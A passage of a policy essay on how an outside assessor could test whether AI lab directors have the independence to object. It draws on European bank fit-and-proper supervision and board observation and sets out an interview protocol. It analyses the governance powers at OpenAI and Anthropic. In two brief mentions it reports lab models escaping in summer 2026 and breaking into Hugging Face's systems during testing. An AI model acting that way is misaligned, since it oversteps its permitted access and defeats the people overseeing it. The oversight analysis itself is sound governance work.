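Documents and dates can show that a director was able to object, but not whether the director would have had the courage to. Bank supervisors have spent more than a decade trying to assess that courage directly by interviewing directors, reading board papers and sometimes sitting in on meetings. Nobody has the same legal powers over AI labs, but a lab could invite an assessor to use the same methods.

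### How European supervisors assess a director

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether their directors are "fit and proper". It assesses each candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, independence of mind and available time, as well as what the candidate adds to the board as a whole.

The current EU-wide criteria are in *Final report on Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2021), from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The agencies published a revised draft in February 2026. *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*, a law-firm summary by Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, gives 31 December 2026 as the latest date for the new version to take effect. The ECB explains its own practice in a 2021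 guide, which it still cited in a July 2026 notice to banks, *Fit and proper* (2026). The guide adds no legal duties. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), the ECB has confirmed that a bank's departure from one of its guides should not by itself prompt supervisors to react.

The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) distinguishes independence of mind from formal independence. The ECB checks formal independence only where national law requires it of certain non-executives, but it expects independence of mind from every director, including executives. Directors need the "courage, conviction and strength" to challenge colleagues' proposals, and they must be able to question management and resist groupthink. They must also have no conflicts of interest serious enough to prevent objective judgement.

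A director with no conflicts of interest may still lack independence of mind. The ECB describes independence of mind as a pattern of behaviour that appears in discussions and decisions, and accepts that it is easier to assess once someone has started the job. An assessor who has seen only a candidate's CV and list of investments has therefore not yet tested it.

Banks and regulators still disagree about where formal independence ends and independence of mind begins. The draft guidelines include cooling-off periods, such as three years before a former chief executive can move to a supervisory role. The Italian banking association, ABI (2026), objected that a recent executive role might affect the formal independence required of some directors, but not the independence of mind required of all. A waiting period makes it less likely that former chief executives will have to judge their own recent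 decisions, though it can't show how they will behave.

#### Conflicts of interest

The ECB presumes that a candidate has a conflict if they hold a senior position at one of the bank's customers, suppliers or competitors, or held one in the past two years. It then uses the value of the relationship to judge whether the conflict is material. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince all run companies that use OpenAI's models, according to the advocacy groups' list. Under the ECB's approach, all four would start with a presumed conflict, and OpenAI would have to explain why each conflict was immaterial or how it would be managed. A board applying Nasdaq's rules might never consider a contract of the same size.

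The ECB's shareholding threshold would work badly for AI labs. The ECB treats a stake of more than 1% in the bank as a material conflict of interest in principle, though it can also find a material conflict below its thresholds. At Anthropic's IPO valuation, 1% would be $15 billion, so a director could own $1 billion of shares and stay far below the threshold. A better test for a lab is what share of the director's wealth is at risk.

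A material conflict doesn't disqualify a candidate if the bank can control it. The ECB may require the director to stay out of certain decisions, sell an investment, give up another post or wait before starting. It can also ask for enough independent directors to offset the conflict. Staying out of decisions works badly for major model releases, so a lab would more often need the director to sell the investment or enough independent directors to offset the conflict.

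#### The board as a whole

Banks must also show that their directors collectively have the right knowledge. Many use a matrix showing which directors know each subject the board needs to understand. The bank then identifies the gaps and explains how a new candidate would help fill them. The ECB wants enough people who know each subject to have a real discussion about it, so a single specialist isn't enough. By that standard, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had a gap until Paul Christiano joined, because nobody else on it could have disputed Zico Kolter's reading of most evidence about model behaviour.

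Huertas and colleagues report that, under the draft guidelines, supervisors would also assess whether the board has experience of building a culture in which people probe and challenge decisions. The draft from the EBA (2026) says that supervisors of large banks should also assess the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control functions. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be to assess whoever runs the team that writes the risk reports.

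#### The interview

Interviews are compulsory for new chief executives and chairs at the top of a banking group, unless the ECB has a good reason to skip one, and optional for other directors. A general interview covers the candidate's duties, knowledge and view of the bank's main risks. If doubts remain, the interview panel can hold a second interview about the specific facts behind them. Panel members should have no conflicts of interest, and the candidate may have to approve and sign a written record of the interview.

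The ECB can require anyone to give it oral explanations. Candidates also sign its *Fit and proper questionnaire* (2021), which warns that they may lose their approval if they give false or incomplete information. An assessor invited by a lab has neither power, but the lab could partly compensate by making cooperation with the assessor a term of each director's appointment.

Research on hiring suggests that structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined many earlier studies of how well selection methods predict performance at work. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a common standard, had an average correlation of 0.42 with later performance, compared with 0.19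 for unstructured interviews. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interviews account for about 18% of the differences in performance, and unstructured interviews for about 4%.

These studies covered ordinary employees, whose managers usually rated their work, and a good rating from a manager doesn't show that an employee would defy that manager. The figures are still a strong reason to ask every director the same questions, but also a reason not to rely on interviews alone, since even the better kind leaves most of the differences in employees' performance unexplained.

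#### Approval, refusal and removal

National law determines whether a new bank director needs the ECB's approval before starting. In countries where directors can start first, new EU law requires large banks to apply for approval at least 30 working days before a new executive director or chair starts.

The ECB can approve a candidate, approve with conditions, or refuse. It may impose a condition only if it could otherwise have refused, and the condition must be specific, with a short deadline. For example, it could require a candidate to sell all shares in a supplier by 30 June, but a promise to "manage" the conflict would be too vague. If the director has already started, the deadline should ideally be no more than six months away. A director who misses the deadline loses the approval. Formal refusals are rare, partly because a bank can quietly withdraw a candidate once supervisors express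 doubts.

Supervision continues after the appointment. Banks must report new facts immediately, including changes in a director's conflicts of interest, whereas a lab that relies on an annual questionnaire could miss a new business tie for months. The ECB can reassess a director at any time and, in severe cases, remove them, but it does not start a reassessment on the basis of a press report alone. It may also interview directors who leave, which would be useful at a lab, where the public explanation of a resignation is often uninformative.

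The ECB pays particular attention to directors who sat on a board during a serious failure and now want to become a chair or an executive. It asks how much each director knew and whether their behaviour was neglectful, passive or active. It can treat inaction as a sign of weak independence of mind, even if the problem lay outside the director's own area. An assessor could ask the same two questions about each member of OpenAI's committee and the escape of the company's models in summer 2026. The assessor should rate a member who knew nothing differently from one who knew and kept quiet.

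### Watching a board meeting

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has gone further than most supervisors in observing directors at work. After the financial crisis it hired organisational psychologists and began to examine behaviour at banks and insurers. It described the approach in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015).

DNB's teams start with documents, questionnaires and interviews, and then attend meetings as silent observers. They record what people do, such as who speaks first, whose questions get no answer, how others react when someone raises a doubt and when the chair closes the discussion, and they keep this record separate from their interpretation. An observer would write "the chair moved on before the finance director had answered" and only later consider whether the chair was suppressing debate or running out of time. The team compares its notes with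 the interviews and documents before discussing the pattern with the board.

Dennis Veltrop and colleagues (2021) surveyed Dutch boards for *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* and found that outside directors felt less safe speaking up when the board and the chief executive saw things differently, and supervised less as a result. Directors may therefore go quiet in the disputes where the public most needs them to speak. A chair who encouraged everyone to take part reduced the problem, so the chair deserves special attention.

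For a lab, an observer could sort each contribution into a few categories.

| Category | Example in a discussion of a release |
| --- | --- |
| Clarifies | Asks what a test measured |
| Tests | Asks why the model might have passed without being safe |
| Seeks alternatives | Asks for the case for a limited release |
| Sets a condition | Withholds approval until a result arrives |
| Opposes | Argues or votes against the release |
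| Deflects | Answers a different question, or promises a later reply |

Two observers should code the meeting separately, because people can easily see what they expect to see. The percentage of remarks on which they agree can be misleading, since some agreement happens by chance. If each observer labelled 90% of remarks as routine and 10% as challenge at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement of 85% would be hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The observers would need more practice before anyone relied on their figures.

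Directors behave differently when someone is watching. Attending several meetings helps, since it is hard for them to keep this up, and the observer's notes can help in interpreting the minutes of meetings that nobody observed. Suppose the observer counts 12 questions that test the evidence, and the company's minutes mention three of them, or a quarter. If earlier minutes mention two such questions, directors might have asked about eight. This estimate is rough, especially if the company secretary wrote fuller minutes because an observer was present.

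There is little published evidence on whether an observer's rating predicts how a board will act in its next crisis. DNB's experience shows that boards can tolerate observation and that trained observers find it useful, but not that a board that performs well in front of observers will stop a profitable product.

### Looking for challenge in minutes and papers

American and British supervisors rely more on documents. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued standards under which directors of large banks should question, challenge and, when necessary, oppose management's proposals. Examiners call this "credible challenge". They look for evidence of it in the minutes and in what followed, such as management answering a question or changing a plan.

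The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) adds that a good board tells management what information it needs. Directors who accept whatever management sends them can object only to what management chose to show them. An assessor at a lab could count how often directors had the contents of the safety report changed, and ask for the emails in which they requested the changes.

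In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Corporate governance: Board responsibilities* (2016) told banks that supervisors expect evidence of effective challenge, particularly on major strategic decisions. The guidance followed the collapse of HBOS, a British bank rescued in 2008. Former HBOS directors had defended their board as well run, but in 2013 a parliamentary commission investigating the bank called its governance a model of "the triumph of process over purpose". HBOS had the usual committees and papers, but its directors had not stopped a reckless growth strategy.

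If supervisors read board minutes for signs of directors challenging management, companies have a reason to write more of these challenges into the minutes. An AI lab that knew an assessor was coming could do the same.

### Whether supervision and strong oversight work

*Can Bank Boards Prevent Misconduct?* (Duc Duy Nguyen, Jens Hagendorff and Arman Eshraghi, 2016) used enforcement actions by American regulators to identify banks that broke rules. Banks whose boards were better placed to monitor management were less likely to commit misconduct of any kind. Boards that were better placed to give advice prevented mainly technical violations. When misconduct occurred at a bank with strong monitoring, it was more likely to be detected, the chief executive was penalized more heavily, and shareholders lost less.

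A strong board can therefore reduce the number of problems while increasing the share that people discover, which makes a simple count of incidents at an AI lab hard to interpret. A lab that discloses six incidents may have a worse safety record than one that discloses none, or just be better at finding them. The study also judged boards by their structure, so well-run banks may have had both better boards and fewer violations. A bank in the sample had broken a rule, but a lab can release a dangerous model without breaking any.

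In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied the staff who supply a board with information. They built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large American banking groups. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

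A cautious bank may choose to hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for many differences between banks but could not assign risk officers at random. Their result is still more encouraging than the poor returns of banks with independent boards during the crisis. It suggests that directors' willingness to object is more useful when someone senior inside the company will give them reasons to object.

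*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined how safety information reached OpenAI's board. A team assessed dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to management and the directors. The group's position was weak because OpenAI's leadership appointed it after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and no rule protected its members from removal. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group, that its members be protected from dismissal, and that it have separate funding. An assessor should check which of these protections exist today and compare the rank and pay of the head of safety with those of the head of product, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with risk officers and chief executives.

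#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blamed both the bank's directors and its supervisors. The full board had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held management responsible for them. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

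The bank's own model once showed that changes in interest rates could cost the bank more than its limit allowed. Managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which removed the breach from the reports without reducing the risk. A lab could do the same by redefining a dangerous capability or dropping a test that a model had failed. An assessor should ask for every change to a safety threshold in the past two years, along with the test results that management had when it proposed each change.

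Supervisors had found many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors had rated its management satisfactory for years, and when they criticised the board in 2022, they didn't force it to act quickly. They began work on an enforcement agreement that year but had not finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve had reason to be lenient in reviewing its own staff, so its criticism of them is fairly convincing.

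An outside assessor can judge a board correctly without changing how the lab is run. Before starting work, the assessor should agree with the lab on who will receive the findings, when the lab must respond, and what the assessor may publish if it does not.

### A protocol for an AI lab

The assessor should choose about five past decisions before speaking to any director. The list should include a release that safety staff disagreed about, a test result close to a limit, a serious incident and a change in safety policy. If the lab chooses the decisions, it will pick the ones that make its board look best.

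For each decision, the assessor should request:

- management's first recommendation, with its date, and each later draft
- every version of the risk report, including comments from safety staff
- the agenda, and any earlier agendas for the same meeting
- the minutes, the secretary's notes if they survive, and the list of follow-up actions
- messages between the chair, the chief executive and the committee's chair in the two weeks before the meeting
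- any briefing that management gave to individual directors

The assessor should then interview people separately, on consecutive days if possible, so that they have less chance to agree on a story. Questions about past events are better than hypothetical ones, because almost any director will say that they would stop a dangerous model, and that answer can't be checked.

| Person | Question | Compare the answer with |
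| --- | --- | --- |
| Director | What did management want from this meeting that it did not get? | Management's first recommendation |
| Director | Which part of the risk report convinced you least? | The report, and what the director asked at the time |
| Director | What did you decide not to raise, and why? | Other directors' accounts |
| Chief executive | What have you dropped or postponed because you expected the board to object? | Drafts from before the meeting |
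| Head of safety | What changed between your first draft and the version the directors read? | Both versions |
| Company secretary | Which items came off the agenda, and who removed them? | Earlier agendas |
| Former director | When did you stop pressing a point, and what happened afterwards? | Minutes and later committee appointments |

Interviewing the chief executive can reveal plans that managers dropped before the board saw them, which would not appear in the board's minutes. The chief executive might invent an example to flatter the board, so the assessor should count an example only if a document from the time supports it.

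The assessor can then classify each answer as confirmed by a document or another witness, unconfirmed, or contradicted. A contradicted answer needs a follow-up interview before it counts against anyone, because people forget meetings. If five directors remember a hard argument and the head of safety remembers none, the directors may be overrating their own scrutiny.

After the interviews, two observers should attend at least three meetings, including one of the safety committee. They should also ask to attend any urgent meeting about a release, because directors have less time to plan how they will appear to the observers.

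Reading the papers for five decisions at 20 hours each takes 100 hours, and interviewing 12 people for 90 minutes each takes 18. If two assessors each do all of this, the total is 236 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, plus the time spent observing meetings. Access is a bigger obstacle than the workload. American law lets a bank show its supervisor confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others in court. A lab that shows such advice to a private assessor may lose that right, so its lawyers will probably remove some pages. The assessor should ask for a list of what they removed and why. Anthropic is publicly listed, so an assessor there would also have to keep market-sensitive information secret and avoid trading the shares.

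### Recognising staged challenge

A board can look demanding without affecting anything. Directors may ask questions that management wrote for them, or set conditions that management has already met. Most signs that a board lacks independence also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management has a finished slide ready for a director's "spontaneous" question | The question was obvious | Look for the question in earlier briefings |
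| Directors argue over small points and pass the main decision in minutes | The main decision was easy | Ask each director what result would have changed their vote |
| The board requires something management had already planned | The directors wanted to make the plan binding | Compare the dates, and see what happened if management missed the deadline |
| The minutes mention "robust discussion" but no question or follow-up | Lawyers prefer short minutes | Ask directors separately what the discussion was about |
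| Challenge increases when an observer attends | The agenda was harder | Compare the minutes of similar meetings |

Evidence that is easy to fake should count for little. Suppose that 90% of willing boards have probing questions in their minutes, and so do 80% of unwilling boards that expect an assessor to read them. Finding such questions then favours "willing" by only 1.1 to 1. Suppose also that 40% of willing boards have made management give up something it wanted, such as a launch date, but only 4% of unwilling boards have. A confirmed case then favours "willing" by 10 to 1. These rates are invented, but a confirmed concession should be stronger evidence than probing questions for any board that knows what an assessor hopes to find.

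### Who could carry out the assessment

Large British listed companies bring in outsiders to review their boards, normally every three years. The board chooses and pays the reviewer, who may want to be hired again. A lab could reduce this conflict of interest by having someone other than the board choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors and need to know how those directors behave before deciding whether to keep them. The OpenAI Foundation formally has the same role, but its board has mostly the same members as the company board it would be having reviewed. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, could choose the reviewer, though someone else would have to assess them.

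Among public bodies, California's attorney general has the strongest legal access to OpenAI. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The office helps set the agenda and must receive timely information. The Foundation must give it advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. But the agreement doesn't require the SSC's members to attend these meetings, and it doesn't give the office the right to approve directors or observe the board.

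The agreement lets the office hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, for which the Foundation must give 21 days' notice. That clause does not cover an expert on board behaviour unless the review is part of such a transaction. California's law on charities gives the attorney general broader powers to investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and to require people to appear and produce documents. The office could use those powers to interview the Foundation's directors, although they would probably answer more frankly in a voluntary review. Delaware's attorney general also supervises the Foundation as a charity and could take part.

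Other rules for AI developers deal with boards only briefly.

| Rule | What it requires of boards | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | An independent majority on the company's board, separate Foundation directors and annual training for shared directors | Outside approval or observation of directors |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee the most serious risks, with adequate resources | Any test of the members' independence of mind |
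| California's SB 53 | Quarterly reports to directors on concerns that staff raise through an internal channel | Any rule on who the directors are |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate | Nothing specific | Any assessment of directors |

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU code, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The code uses a phrase from European bank law, "the management body in its supervisory function", for the directors who oversee managers, but it doesn't include bank law's fit-and-proper assessment of those directors. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these developers, including by requesting documents. It could ask how a lab's risk committee works, but it can't reject a committee member.

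Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. An assessor can ask for each quarterly report and then ask the directors what they did about it. The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but lets them decide what that governance should be.

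The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Officials could learn a lot about a model this way without meeting the directors who approved it.

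## Checking whether an objection can take effect

A director with the courage to object may still keep quiet if the objection would change nothing. Before inferring much from a director's silence, an assessor therefore has to find out who can remove the director, whether the safety committee can halt a decision or only advise on it, who can amend those rules, and what staff, investors or suppliers could do if the directors held firm.

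A simple model shows how much power can matter. Suppose a director objects when:

chance of success × value of success > chance of losing the seat × value of the seat

On a strong committee, a director who objects to a release might have an 80% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of losing their seat. This director will object if they value stopping the release more than an eighth as much as the seat (0.1 ÷ 0.8). On a weak committee, where those chances might be 5% and 40%, a director will object only if they value stopping the release more than eight times as much as the seat (0.4 ÷ 0.05), a threshold 64 times as high.

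These invented numbers show why silence on a powerless board is weak evidence about its members' character. An objection from such a board is unusually good evidence of courage, though it may not help the public.

A director with no hope of winning a vote may still object to warn other people, a reason the model leaves out. In China, directors' dissent seldom blocked a proposal, but investors, journalists and banks reacted once companies disclosed the dissent. Votes at AI labs stay private, so a director who loses one can warn fewer people. At Anthropic, the director could tell the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who can replace most of the board. At OpenAI, the director could go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The assessor should check that the directors' confidentiality agreements allow these disclosures.

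### Who can remove the director

*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, 2017) examines companies where one person holds enough votes to decide director elections alone, which no one can do in a company with many small shareholders. This controller chooses the independent directors and decides whether they stay. Even directors who pass every test of formal independence therefore have a reason to please the controller and little reason to protect anyone else.

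Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed giving outside investors a say in appointing or keeping some directors, who would review decisions on which the controller has a conflict of interest. Israeli law similarly lets outside shareholders renew certain directors' terms over a controller's objection. For safety decisions, outside investors are a poor choice for this role because a delay may cost them money too, so a body that owns no shares would be better suited to it.

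Meta is an AI developer with a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds about 60% of the votes, so he can replace any director at the next annual meeting, if not sooner. If a committee of Meta's directors voted to delay a model, he could end the delay by replacing them.

In 2016, one such committee, made up of three independent directors of Facebook (now Meta), negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg over new shares that would let him give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, quoting messages in which one of the three, Marc Andreessen, privately coached Zuckerberg during the talks. Facebook defended the committee's work but dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, now a director of OpenAI, also sat on the committee. She did not write the messages, but an assessor could ask what she would do differently now.

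Nobody at OpenAI has the voting power that Zuckerberg has at Meta. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors as "sole", but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them. The assessor should check the company's charter to see whether anyone besides the Foundation can remove a director.

The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors depend on one another for their seats. If its bylaws let a simple majority remove a member, any six of the eleven could remove Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, the two who don't sit on the company's board. The agreement named Kolter as chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at the time of the reorganisation but did not guarantee that he would keep the job.

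Anthropic has a controlling shareholder, but that shareholder can't elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the company's share sale closed, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
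| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the 18 billion shares implied by Anthropic's valuation at the IPO. They could give away almost all of these shares and keep their 50.1% of the vote, because that majority comes from the single Class F share. Issuing new shares can't dilute their majority.

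Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the vote follows the split among Class A shareholders. Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains, but six could tie three to three. Public investors would then have much more influence. Rijo found that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares, so he would also have much more influence.

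Bebchuk and Hamdani's warning therefore applies to Yasmin Razavi's seat, which the co-founders now control, but much less to the trust's four seats. The trust resembles the remedy Bebchuk and Hamdani propose, except that its directors answer to trustees without shares instead of to outside investors. How well this protects a director depends on the trustees. In October, one of the five trustee seats was empty, so if the trustees decide by majority, two of the remaining four could block the removal of any director, whether or not that director had opposed management.

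### Whether the committee can halt a decision

OpenAI's SSC has strong formal powers. Under the agreement with California, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so management can't remove that power by raising a threshold. The company must also sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

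An approval right is stronger than a right to object, because it blocks a release when the committee doesn't reach a decision. Suppose two of the five members favour a release, two oppose it and the fifth is ill. The release has to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but it can go ahead if the committee only has a right to object. The assessor should read the contract to see which rule applies, and whether the company may proceed if the committee hasn't answered by the launch date.

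The committee's power is less clear before a release, when a model can already do harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, and employees can use a dangerous model for months before any customer does. The committee's remit covers model development, which suggests that it could stop a training run, but the agreement mentions halting only in connection with releases. An assessor should ask whether the committee must approve the start of a large training run, wide staff use of an unreleased model, and early access for business partners. If a manager decides which questions count as safety questions, management can keep a decision away from the committee by calling it commercial.

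If the company defied the committee and released a model, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors. Either step would probably need the support of the Foundation's board, where the company's directors hold nine of eleven seats. The attorney general could also go to the San Francisco court that hears disputes over the agreement.

Anthropic's directors usually have to intervene to stop a release, because ordinary releases don't need their approval. A Delaware board can overrule the company's managers on any matter, so if all four of the trust's seats were filled, its directors could outvote the other three and order a delay. But they would first have to learn of the problem and get it onto an agenda. Because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, the assessor should check whether the bylaws let other directors call an urgent meeting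 without her consent.

Published accounts differ on what the trustees can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from just before the October filing, says the trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

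The two accounts are compatible if the trustees act mainly through the directors they choose. Before the IPO, according to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the transfer, or replace directors who refused. That could work for a deal that takes months to complete, but it would be too slow for a release only days away unless the directors already agreed with the trustees.

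### Who can change the rules

A veto gives little protection if the people it restrains can repeal it. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board set out the SSC's authority in a written resolution on 15 September 2024, and the same board could presumably rewrite it. California's attorney general must get advance notice of such a change, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. OpenAI must send material amendments to the contract between the Foundation and the company "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

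The Foundation's control of the company has firmer protection. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes in board elections. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The agreement doesn't let the attorney general veto such changes. To stop one, the office would have to rely on its general powers over charities or show that OpenAI had broken a commitment.

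The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and has the right to approve these changes, only while it holds a special class of stock, also called Class N but unrelated to Anthropic's. The SSC's approval right comes from the separate contract instead. The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the stock. This deserves attention if OpenAI goes public, because new investors may dislike a company whose board they can't elect. An assessor should ask whether banks or investors have proposed any change to these rights, and who is negotiating for the Foundation. If the company's chair is negotiating for it, the same person may be representing both sides.

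The independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on how easily others can override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from before the trust had appointed most of the board, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had earlier described the power to make changes without the trustees' consent as a failsafe for an experimental design. Using it would require a large majority of stockholders, and that threshold would rise as the trust gained power.

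Critics have been right that an override exists, but the IPO changed who could use it. Before the offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors. In October, loops did not find this power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement. If the new Class F share counts in a vote on the trust, outside investors can no longer form a majority without the co-founders.

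The reading of the prospectus by Mowshowitz, that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust, fits a report from before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which said that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. An assessor should use them to establish:

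- which classes of stock vote on an override, and what majority each must reach
- whether the Class F share counts for 50.1% in that vote
- whether an override abolishes the trust, removes its directors or reverses a single decision
- whether the trustees get notice and time to respond
- whether the co-founders can change the employees' voting rights beforehand

The need for employees' support could be a valuable check. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its concern about safety, and they might refuse to help the co-founders remove directors who had delayed a dangerous model. But employees own shares, work for the co-founders and may trust them more than trustees they have never met. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so anyone who joined a rival in protest would give up a vote on the trust's future.

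The threat of an override could also make directors hold back. If employees would back the co-founders in seven out of ten disputes over a model they were determined to release, the trust's directors could expect to win only three, and might save their influence for a later dispute. The co-founders would also have reason to hesitate, because a listed company must report changes to its board and charter within four business days. Customers and governments would soon know that Anthropic's founders had overruled the people appointed to restrain them.

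This balance will change as the co-founders leave. The Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Class A shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would still elect the majority. The assessor should check whether the override becomes easier or harder then, because directors could be well protected from founders but exposed to investors who want faster releases.

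### What staff, investors and suppliers could do

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four of the board's six members (Adam D'Angelo, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to do so. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, whom the four removed as chair. The nonprofit controlled the company, so neither investors nor employees had a vote that could reverse the decision. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

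The dismissal lasted less than a week. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than nine in ten employees threatened to accept. One of them was Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, which made the threat credible. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

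When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they told employees almost nothing beyond their complaint about his candour. A fuller explanation might have won them some support, but it could have exposed them to lawsuits or revealed who had spoken to them. They also had no replacement chief executive the staff would accept. An assessor can ask a current board whether it has a credible interim leader, its own lawyers and a plan for explaining a safety decision to employees.

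A one-month delay would provoke a weaker reaction than the loss of a popular chief executive. Few people would resign over it, and Microsoft or another company would have little to gain by hiring them. The danger grows with the length of the delay and how much it hurts each group.

| Group | What it could do | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Leave, or threaten to leave with a manager | How much of their pay is in shares, and the date of the next share sale |
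| Investors | Withhold money or press for new directors | When the lab next needs funding, and on what conditions |
| Suppliers | Charge more, or withhold money or computing capacity | Revenue targets, delivery milestones and default clauses |
| Customers | Cancel contracts or move to a rival | Promised models and dates |

The assessor should check whether the company's contracts with suppliers could make it more expensive to delay a release. For example, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips it rents to Anthropic. The interest rate is normally 9% a year, but Rijo reports that it is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued the whole $42 billion at the higher rate, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year. A delayed release would not necessarily put Anthropic in breach,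 so the assessor should ask its finance staff which events would. If a delay could trigger the higher rate, the directors should know that before the meeting, because management may cite the cost as a reason to drop an objection.

Staff can also strengthen a cautious board. Directors who delay a release on the advice of the company's researchers can expect some employees to defend them, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 had few visible allies inside the company. The letter from three dismissed OpenAI researchers in October 2026 suggests that such allies may lose their jobs for speaking up.

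### Whether guardians can do too much

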